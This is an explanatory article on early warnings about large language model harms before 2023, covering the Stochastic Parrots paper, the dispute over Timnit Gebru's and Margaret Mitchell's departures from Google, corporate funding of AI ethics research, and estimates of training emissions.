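# Early warnings about harms from large language models, and the researchers who gave them, before 2023

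## Language models and their risks before ChatGPT

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict missing text or the text that comes next. Speech recognisers and translation programs have used small ones since the 1980s. From 2018 a few companies began to build far larger ones, with many more adjustable numbers and much more training text, mostly gathered from the web. Between about 2016 and the end of 2022, researchers in language technology, fairness and AI ethics described how such systems could do harm. Training them used large amounts of energy, at a price few could afford. They could repeat the prejudices of the web, reveal personal details from their training text, and produce fluent prose that readers trusted too much. The main warnings were in print before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

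### Predicting the next word

A language model uses the preceding text, called the context, to assign each token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The detective was a", for example, it might assign 12% to "man", 4% to "woman" and 0.0001% to "teapot", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To write text, a program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

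*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model with sentences of this pattern for 388 occupations. For 83% of them, a male word was more likely to follow than a female one. If the paper used natural logarithms, the average log ratio it reports is equivalent to roughly three to one in favour of male words. The percentages in the example, 12 and 4, are invented to match that ratio.

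The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, the adjustable numbers that it multiplies and adds to turn a context into a prediction. The parameters start out random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction at each position in the text with the actual word there. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. With the figures above, the penalty is about 2.1 if the text continues "man" and about 3.2 if it continues "woman". The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over billions of words. If the training data mention male detectives more often than female ones, a model with the same skew gets the lowest average penalty, so it can learn to associate detectives with men without anyone programming that in. Several of the warnings start from the fact that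 this procedure favours whatever matches the text and does not separately test whether the text is true, fair or private.

This first, expensive stage is called pre-training. In a second stage, called fine-tuning, a developer can continue training the same parameters on a much smaller, single-purpose set of examples, such as film reviews that people have marked as favourable or unfavourable.

### From BERT to Switch-C

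Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google made the two-stage recipe standard with BERT. They hid 15% of the tokens in a text at random and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters and learned from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). BERT was useful for fine-tuning rather than for writing paragraphs. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single rented Google processor and gave the best results to date on eleven language tasks. Other researchers adopted the model very quickly.

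OpenAI instead kept to plain next-word prediction. It announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages of some quality, the developers followed links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and others had voted up. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more, but only about half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

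GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues started from 45 terabytes of compressed web text, filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, and added books, Wikipedia and a larger collection of Reddit-linked pages. The model needed surprisingly little fine-tuning. A user could put a few English sentences with their French translations into the prompt, then one more English sentence, and the model would continue the pattern by translating it, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues call this few-shot learning.

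GPT-3's developers also had an argument for building larger models. Across their models, prediction loss fell along a power law as computing grew, with each tenfold increase cutting it by about the same fraction. Sceptics had argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward, because doubling a model's size had recently gained only 1.5 percentage points on a test that requires a model to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 gained 8 points on that test without examples in the prompt, and 18 with them.

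In January 2021 Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, described Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion parameters. Two months later the best-known statement of the warnings appeared, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (from here on, the Stochastic Parrots paper), with a table of recent models. These are the main steps in it:

| Model | Maker | Year | Parameters | Training text |
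|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| RoBERTa (Large) | Facebook | 2019 | 355 million | 161 GB |
| MegatronLM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T5-11B | Google | 2020 | 11 billion | 745 GB |
| T-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| GShard | Google | 2020 | 600 billion | not given |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

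(The years are those of formal publication, hence 2019 for BERT. The full table leaves out GPT-2 and includes two models smaller than BERT, since some researchers were working on compact versions at the same time.)

From the first row to the last, the number of parameters grew about 4,600-fold and the amount of training text about 47-fold. The two did not grow in proportion. RoBERTa, for example, is hardly bigger than BERT but was trained on ten times as much text.

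Parameter counts are also a misleading measure of computing, most clearly in the case of Switch-C. In each of its layers, a small router sends every token to one of 2,048 alternative blocks of parameters, so most of the model is unused for any given word. Fedus and colleagues put its computing per sequence at 890 billion operations, against 6.3 trillion for an 11-billion-parameter model of the older design. Switch-C therefore had about 140 times as many parameters but did about a seventh of the computing. The extra parameters did not always improve results, either. On a standard question-answering test, Switch-C scored below a related model that had a quarter of its parameters but did far more computing per word. "Too big" can therefore mean too many parameters, too much computing or too much text, and the warnings do not all concern the same one.

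### What the models were used for

Most of these systems did not write anything that the public read. Bender and colleagues trace their uses through three generations. The earliest models counted how often sequences of words occurred, usually sequences of five words or fewer, and helped other programs choose between possible wordings. For example, a speech recogniser that could not tell "ice cream" from "I scream" by sound took the likelier of the two. In the 2010s researchers extracted word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, from language models. The embeddings improved programs that label and classify text, for instance by picking out the names in a document or judging whether a review is favourable. BERT and its successors took over those tasks and added others that look more like handling meaning, such as summarising an article or answering questions about it.

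In 2020, a person might encounter a language model without knowing it, as a component of a captioning, translation or sorting system. GPT-3 could write at length, but OpenAI kept it on its own servers and decided who could use it. Its output still reached the public at times, as when someone had a GPT-3 bot post on Reddit in the autumn of 2020.

ChatGPT brought the output of language models to new readers. OpenAI (2022) built it by fine-tuning a successor of GPT-3. Trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores to train ChatGPT further. The company released ChatGPT free as a "research preview" and conceded in the announcement that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and could respond to harmful instructions or show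 bias. AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported that it had over a million users in less than a week.

### Two kinds of harm

The models mostly worked out of sight, so the early critics needed a vocabulary that covered more than offensive sentences, and they took it from work on machine learning in general. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), Harini Suresh and John Guttag credit Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues with a 2017 distinction between kinds of harm. Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, also presented it that year in a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo Australia, she pointed out that "bias" in machine learning usually means an error of estimation or sampling, and that the field talked much less about unequal effects on people.

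Representational harm occurs when someone is portrayed in a negative, stereotyped or denigrating way because of the group they belong to, as when a story generator makes every detective a man. Allocational harm occurs when a system gives a group less of some good, such as jobs or loans. For example, a program that sorts job applications might rank women lower because its language model associates the work with men. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) applies both definitions to language models and adds that representational harm often contributes to allocational harm but can also be damaging in its own right.

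The early evidence is much stronger on what models contained than on how they affected people. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues sorted papers on bias in language technology by the harm that their techniques addressed, and put four under allocation and more than forty under stereotyping. Probably one reason is that a researcher can look for stereotypes in a model on a laptop, whereas showing an allocation harm, such as a lost job, requires a deployed system and a record of its decisions. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* proposes measuring "capability fairness" instead, meaning whether a model performs a task equally well for different groups. This is easier to measure, but it is only an expectation that unequal performance leads to unequal outcomes.

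### The Stochastic Parrots paper

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" appeared on 1 March 2021 in the proceedings of FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and its authors presented it there on 10 March. It lists four authors. Emily M. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student there. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") are AI researchers who say that Google had recently fired them. According to a note at the end, the paper had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names because their employer demanded it. Bender (2022), a set of lecture slides titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lists the other three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The press coverage listed on the University of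 Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page begins in December 2020, before the paper appeared in the proceedings.

Bender and colleagues first discuss the environmental harm and financial cost of training, which they say fall hardest on the people who benefit least. They argue that web text over-represents the views of socially dominant groups, which they call "hegemonic", and that developers gather so much of it that nobody can document what it contains. They also worry that high scores on tests of language understanding may draw research effort into systems that, in their view, do not understand language at all. Finally, they warn of harms that arise when readers take a model's text for the words of someone accountable, including stereotyping, abuse, propaganda for extremists, and mistranslations that lead to arrests. They list the extraction of personal data from a model alongside these risks.

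"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reaches a milder conclusion than its reputation suggests. It does not call for a ban, but asks researchers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost first, collect only as much text as they can document, consider possible failures before building, and work on approaches that do not depend on ever larger models. It also considers the objection that larger models might help marginalized people, for instance through better automatic captions for deaf people. It responds that speech recognition can be improved in other ways, and that the largest models are too slow for live captioning anyway. If large models did prove essential, it adds, researchers could look for ways to limit their misuse, such as detectable marks in synthetic text.

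*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and colleagues, drew mostly on existing evidence. Bender told UW News in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) that the answers came from "surveying literature across a broad range of fields". For example, Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated the energy used to train language models in 2019, and Samuel Gehman and colleagues had shown that harmless prompts could produce abusive text. The paper brought such findings together and linked them to the size of the models. Because it reported no new experiments, each warning is about as strong as the study behind it, and the claim that language models do not understand language rests largely on a philosophical argument.

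Companies had also issued warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It published a small version first, then larger ones in stages, and the full model that November. Brown and colleagues discussed misuse, bias and energy use in their GPT-3 paper. They had monitored forums where fraudsters and propagandists share methods. People there discussed language models, but the researchers found few experiments and no successful deployments since the months after GPT-2's release. They concluded that the threat from these groups was not immediate, but expected that to change as models became more reliable.

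In October 2020 OpenAI and Stanford University brought together researchers from several fields to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the meeting. Participants worried, to different degrees, about disinformation, bias and jobs. One doubted that machine-generated propaganda would be cheaper than propaganda written by people, while others thought it clearly would be. Some suggested that a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, which made it urgent to settle norms for using the models. The summary mentions no proposal to stop making the models larger.

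## The researchers who gave the warnings and the dispute at Google

Most of the early critics had studied other kinds of software before they turned to language models. In the mid-2010s the pressing concern was programs that score or classify people, for instance to estimate who will repay a loan or commit another crime. In 2014 researchers who worried about such programs began to meet at a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. According to *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026), the workshop moved between large machine-learning conferences and led to a separate conference in 2018 under the ACM, a professional society for computing. Its organisers first called it FAT and later FAccT. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists joined the computer scientists there.

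Specialists in language technology were having a similar discussion. In 2016 Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit published "The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing", which warned among other things that systems trained on some people's language could serve others badly. The field held its first workshop on ethics the following year. The two communities read each other's work. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) mapped the citations around FAccT papers in *Four Years of FAccT*, and one of the ten largest clusters was about bias in word embeddings.

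Timnit Gebru helped found Black in AI, a group that promotes the work of Black researchers in machine learning and offers them mentors. She and several colleagues treated the make-up of the field and the faults of its products as a single subject, which is one reason the dispute at Google was about both a paper and diversity.

### Gender Shades

"Gender Shades", a study of software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's, made the critics' method widely known. Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Gebru, then at Microsoft, presented it at the first FAT conference in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by gender and skin shade. Then they ran the photographs through three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++.

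Each product was right for roughly nine faces in ten overall, but Buolamwini and Gebru also calculated the errors separately for each combination of gender and skin shade. No product was wrong more than 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, while the worst product for darker-skinned women was wrong 34.7% of the time. An average over the whole set, or even over all women, would have hidden much of this difference.

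The audit required photographs with known answers and a decision about which groups to compare, both of which other researchers could copy. It did not require the companies' cooperation or access to their code. The method only partly carries over to language models, because a face classifier's answer is right or wrong, while a prompt such as "The detective was a" has no correct continuation. An auditor of a language model therefore has to decide what would count as fair before measuring anything, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

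### Universities, ethics teams and developers

By 2020, people in three positions were publishing on the harms of language models. Academics such as Emily Bender could write what they liked, but could not examine the inner workings of the largest models. Companies had set up ethics teams. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's, which was part of Google Brain, the company's best-known AI laboratory. Its members were close to the systems, but Google had a say in what they published. Some of the developers wrote about the same harms themselves. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper has a long section on them, and researchers at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, published catalogues of risks in 2021 and 2022.

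The groups overlapped a good deal. The Stochastic Parrots paper originally had seven authors, five at Google and two at the University of Washington. Companies paid for part of the academics' research and sponsored their main conference.

Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, points out that the GPT-3 paper raised some of the same problems as the Stochastic Parrots paper and won a best-paper award at a leading conference that year. This suggests that companies don't always suppress bad news, since OpenAI arguably had more reason than Google to keep quiet: GPT-3 was its only commercial product. Kahn guesses that a very large corporation is less willing to pay people to criticise its technology in public. It may matter as much that the GPT-3 paper described the harms while presenting a bigger model, whereas the Stochastic Parrots paper asked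 whether anyone should be building bigger models.

### From submission to exit

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors submitted the paper to FAccT in October 2020. According to Vice, Google had approved it internally beforehand. In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it.

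On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered Kacholia to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure her team could cope. In the second, to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices", dismissed its diversity programmes and advised readers to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". Platformer reproduced the second email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

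Her employment ended the next day. By her account, which Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) takes from an earlier news report, a senior manager told her staff of her resignation before she knew of it. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote. She told reporters that her managers had called the second email inconsistent with a manager's duties and ended her employment immediately.

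Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's version in a leaked email to staff. He wrote that Gebru had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. He also complained that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, when the company wanted two weeks for its review. A "cross-functional team" of reviewers had then concluded that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and "ignored too much relevant research" (Fortune, 2020). Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, reports that the omissions included work on reducing some of the harms. Gebru called the review opaque and irregular, and members of her team also disputed Dean's account.

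### What can be established

Accounts of Gebru's exit differ over whether she was fired or resigned, but both sides agree that she set conditions and said she would leave if Google did not meet them. She had proposed to leave later, after a handover, and Vice reports that the date was to be negotiated. Google rejected the conditions and ended her employment at once. The published accounts do not settle whether this was legally a resignation, but "accepted her resignation" is at best an incomplete description, because Google decided when she would leave.

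Dean's criticism of the paper is harder to judge because he was writing about that autumn's draft. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, and the March 2021 version discusses some ways of limiting harm, but acceptance does not prove that the paper gave research on remedies enough attention. Authors ordinarily add missing references in revision, so Dean's objection alone does not explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn.

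The evidence about motive is circumstantial. Google was using BERT in its search engine and renting out the specialised processors on which BERT ran best. A Google employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult its policy and public-relations staff on certain topics. This evidence makes commercial caution a plausible motive, but it does not show what Kacholia or Dean was thinking. A manager could also have objected sincerely to the late submission or the email to the mailing list.

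### The protests and Mitchell's dismissal

By the morning of 4 December, more than 1,400 people had signed an open letter in support of Gebru, nearly 600 of them at Google. Five days later, more than 5,300 had signed, including over 2,200 at Google. The signatories wanted the managers who had rejected the paper to explain the process to the ethics team. They also asked for a public explanation and a commitment to academic freedom. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff an investigation.

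The protest was also about race. Black employees made up 3.4% of Google's US workforce in 2020, and the company had reported that more Black women were leaving than before. Gebru was one of its most prominent Black researchers, and Google had often pointed to her work as a sign of progress. Buolamwini said the dismissal "severely undermines Google's credibility" on ethics research and auditing.

While still at Google, Mitchell protested openly and wrote that racism and sexism lay behind what had happened to Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its computer systems. By her account, she had used a program to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Google dismissed her on 19 February and confirmed that it had done so. Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct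 and security rules by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. The two accounts of what she did are compatible, since a search for evidence of discrimination could also have included confidential files, but they differ on whether the search was the real reason for her dismissal. The Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, had said when she was locked out that it was concerned about retaliation.

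On the day of Mitchell's dismissal, Pichai sent staff an email that included an admission by the head of research that Gebru's case "should have been handled with more sensitivity". The company said it would grade executives on diversity goals. It had just put its scattered ethics teams under Marian Croak, one of its most senior Black executives. SouthGATV's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, a repost of a CNN report from March 2021, describes further departures and outsiders' growing distrust of Google's research.

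The affair drew more public attention to the paper than anything in it did. The University of Washington's list of press coverage has seven articles from before the paper's publication, including one in German and one in Norwegian. The drawback was that many people first encountered the argument about language models as part of an employment dispute. The university's list also includes a Bloomberg story from April 2022 headed "Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm".

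Some colleagues concluded from the episode that companies could not be trusted to fund their own critics. Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's team, and Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google after helping to organise staff protests, argued this in WIRED's *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020). If they were right, the problem would extend beyond Google, since companies also paid for much of the work done at universities.

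### Who paid for the research

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla had already begun to count the academics who had received money from large technology companies. They searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track computer science researchers at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for money from 14 such companies. They classed researchers as working on ethics if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015.

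| Professors | Company grant or award, of those with known funding | The same, of all | Any financial tie, of those with known history | The same, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% | 29% | 84% | 47% |
| Those working on AI | 58% | 36% | 88% | 56% |
| Those with an ethics paper | 58% | 39% | 97% | 65% |

The best-known figure, 97%, represents 32 of 33 people and leaves out 16 more whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could not trace. A "financial tie" could be an internship or a doctoral stipend from many years earlier. The true share of ethics authors who had received grants or awards could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the untraced professors had received any, to 71%, if all of them had. Hardly anyone in the leading departments seems to have been free of financial ties. The ethics authors were no more likely than other AI professors to have had a company grant,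 which gives no reason to think that companies had singled them out.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the tobacco industry, which funded decades of research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. They do not allege that technology companies have the same intent, and they concede that four elite departments may not be typical. They claim that money influences what people choose to study even when nobody means it to. They did not test this, because they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. The best evidence for the claim comes from medicine, where reviews of drug trials have found that company-funded trials more often favour the company's product.

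*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) applied the argument to the conference itself. Its sponsors in 2021 included DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Twitter, as well as several charitable foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation.

Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper on Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University checked whether the software met the "four-fifths" guideline in US employment law, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If half the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should. The software met the guideline, but Pymetrics had funded the audit and agreed its scope, and four of the paper's eight authors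 worked at the company, including its chief executive. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

The arrangement was nearly the opposite of Gender Shades, where the auditors had asked nobody's permission. In return, the Northeastern researchers got access to source code that no outsider could have seen, and they disclosed the relationship in the paper. Young and colleagues accept that the result might have been the same without the money, but they object that a paper with an unfavourable result would probably never have been submitted, so readers see only the audits that companies like. This explains persuasively how bias could enter the record, but it rests on one case, and Young and colleagues did not try to measure how common such papers were.

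### Who took part, and what they studied

Laufer and colleagues sorted all 224 papers and abstracts from FAccT's first four years by subject. Fairness came up in 69% of them, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%, with some papers counted under more than one subject. Most of the fairness papers compared a system's results for different groups. Of the 75 that used a ready-made dataset, about one in five used the same table of American incomes, and nearly as many used one set of criminal-risk scores. The accountability papers mostly proposed audits and industry standards, and contained little about regulation. A paper on whether language models had grown too big was therefore unusual for the conference that published it.

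Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Sixty replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Only 6.5% responded, so the exact shares mean little, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the absence of conservatives if they were at all common in the community. Several respondents worried about industry, including one who feared that companies would adopt the research in ways that "only minimally help those affected by algorithmic systems".

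The community that accused the web of over-representing dominant groups also relied heavily on Western participants in its own research. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, looked at 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that had human participants from identifiable countries. In 84% of these, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. The reuse of a few American datasets accounts for part of this. The critics' evidence thus covered a narrower population than the one they wanted to defend, which limits what it can show about people elsewhere but does not make it wrong.

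The argument about company money has continued. In the summer of 2025, Dudy and colleagues ran an online poll of the FAccT community in which participants wrote short statements and voted on them. The 128 participants were divided over how much corporate funding or presence was right, but 72% disagreed and 3% agreed with a statement that sponsorship should be cut by ending financial support for conference attendees. Sponsors' money helps people without funding from a rich university to attend, so refusing it could make the conference less diverse.

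### After Google

On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she left Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), outside both the companies and the universities. Charitable foundations including Ford and MacArthur funded it, and Hanna joined her there. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for anyone to download, where she became chief ethics scientist. Bender stayed at the University of Washington and in 2025 published a book with Hanna for general readers, *The AI Con*. The paper's four listed authors still worked together at times, and in 2023 they jointly replied to an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models.

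On 30 September 2026 the Stockholm foundation Right Livelihood named Gebru one of the year's four laureates. Newspapers often call its prize, which dates from 1980, the "alternative Nobel". The foundation chose from 200 nominations in 72 countries, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) praises her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for building technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency", but does not mention language models.

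Gebru has also come to focus on power. In an interview the next day, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused the heads of the leading AI companies of presenting "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She wanted the courts to hold the whole industry liable under existing laws, a broader demand than her 2020 request that Google say who had reviewed a paper.

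## The costs of larger models in energy, money and labour

Bender and colleagues begin their list of dangers with the cost of training, and take most of their figures from one study published two years earlier. That study's most quoted emissions estimate was about 88 times too high. By 2020, however, OpenAI had trained a model whose estimated emissions were nearly twice the mistaken figure, so the error weakens their argument less than its size suggests.

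### From parameters to emissions

In an ordinary language model, each token of training text costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. Each of its processors managed about 24.6 trillion operations a second in practice, and at that speed 10,000 of them take about 15 days. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the work. (Switch-C is an exception, since most of its parameters sit idle for any one token.)

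Running time then turns into emissions in two steps:

energy = power draw × hours × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A value of 1.58 means that cooling and other support systems use 58 units of electricity for every 100 the computers use. Carbon intensity is the weight of carbon dioxide, or its warming equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a power grid emits per kilowatt-hour.

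In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the energy use, emissions and cost of training the Transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design developers later reused for BERT and GPT-3. The larger version had 213 million parameters. Training it took 84 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors that drew about 1.515 kilowatts, for a total of 127 kilowatt-hours. Multiplying by 1.58 to account for data-centre overhead raises the total to 201 kilowatt-hours. At the American grid's average of 0.433 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, training emitted 87 kg, about a tenth of one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco. The electricity would have cost about $24, and renting the processors between $289 and $981. Most of the cost of training is hardware, so a model can be too expensive for a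 university even when the electricity to train it costs little.

### The 284 tonnes

Most of the other results were similarly modest. By the same method, training the smaller version of BERT was estimated to emit about 650 kg of carbon dioxide. The exception was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a model and keeps the best. Researchers at Google had used one to improve the Transformer, and had reported that it took 979 million training steps. The large Transformer needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight processors. Strubell and colleagues scaled this up and estimated that the search took 274,120 hours, used 656,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year, so the search seemed to have emitted as much as one person does in 57 years.

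The search also improved translation only slightly. Researchers score machine translations from 0 to 100 using BLEU, which measures how many of their words and short phrases also occur in a human translation. The new design scored 29.7 from English to German, a gain of 0.1, and Strubell and colleagues estimated that the computing for it cost about $150,000.

Bender and colleagues repeat both numbers, but wrongly write that Strubell's group trained the model with the search. The group never ran the search and estimated its energy use from Google's published description. A month after the Stochastic Parrots paper, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) explained in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* why the estimate was too high. To save time, Google's program had compared designs by training small models on a reduced task, and the researchers had built only the winners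 at full size. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size models throughout, which made their energy estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for a further factor of nearly five. The search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes.

Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google, among them Jeff Dean, who had defended the company's rejection of the Stochastic Parrots paper a few months earlier. They had an obvious interest in a low number, but the 2019 study contains evidence for their correction. Its table lists 2.2 million processor-hours for the search on graphics processors and under 33,000 on Google's own chips. Those chips were only four or five times as fast, far too little to explain the difference. The second figure matches Google's records, which show 200 chips running for 6.8 days, so the running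 time behind the $150,000 was about right and only the emissions estimate was far off.

Strubell's method did not consistently overestimate energy use. For the ordinary Transformer, Patterson and colleagues calculated 316 kilowatt-hours, compared with Strubell's 201, because they measured a higher power draw.

They also complained that newspapers had treated the search's emissions as those of training any model. A search is done once, like a manufacturer's design work for a light bulb. Google reused the improved design in a chatbot called Meena, which by their estimate saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, fifteen times what the search had emitted. Their argument is fair, though it credits the search with savings on a chatbot that itself emitted 96 tonnes.

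A less famous part of the 2019 study has held up better. Strubell had kept the logs from developing a language-analysis program with others. Training the program once took 120 hours and cost $52 to $175 at cloud prices. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, which used 27 years of processor time and cost $103,000 to $350,000 at the same prices. Papers normally describe only the final run, so they could leave out nearly all of a project's computing.

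### What larger models emitted

Patterson and colleagues also calculated the footprint of several recent language models, using measurements from Google and, for GPT-3, from OpenAI. The table compares some of them with BLOOM, which BigScience, an international group of researchers, trained on a public supercomputer in France in 2022.

| Training run | Parameters | Energy (MWh) | Grid (kg per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
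|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, 2019 estimate | – | 656 | 0.433 | 284 |
| Architecture search, corrected | – | 7.5 | 0.431 | 3.2 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 86 | 0.545 | 47 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 179 | 0.403 | 72 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 0.429 | 552 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 433 | 0.057 | 25 |

(These figures cover electricity only and leave out the manufacture of the hardware. They also ignore clean power that Google bought to match its use, which would lower the Switch Transformer to 59 tonnes.)

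GPT-3's 552 tonnes equal about three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. The figure is less certain than it looks, because Patterson and colleagues used the average for the American grid instead of data from the site where OpenAI trained the model. Even so, it is higher than the estimate for the best-known example of a wasteful model, which their reply refuted.

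The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to emissions. BLOOM has almost the same number as GPT-3, but training it emitted about a twenty-second as much. Its developers used a third of the electricity, and each kilowatt-hour produced less than a seventh of the emissions, since most French power is nuclear. On GPT-3's assumed grid, BLOOM's training would have emitted about 186 tonnes. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on later models, makes the same point with OPT, another model of GPT-3's size, whose developers used a grid that emitted 0.231 kg per kilowatt-hour, for a total of 82 tonnes.

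Sasha Luccioni and colleagues studied BLOOM's footprint, including emissions from work that developers seldom report. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the final training run caused only about 37% of the project's computing emissions, and trial runs and evaluation caused the rest. That share implies a total of about 68 tonnes.

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), by researchers at Google, argues that better designs, better chips and cleaner sites had cut the emissions from training a model as good as the original Transformer 65-fold. But developers used much of the saving to train larger models, which economists call a rebound effect. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts the emissions from training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 15,000 tonnes, 27 times GPT-3's. Estimates of this kind can be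 badly wrong when companies publish little. The same method gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against published figures of 50 to 80, because it assumes the wrong location and electricity mix. Even with an error of that size, GPT-4 would still be far above anything in the table.

### Who pays and who benefits

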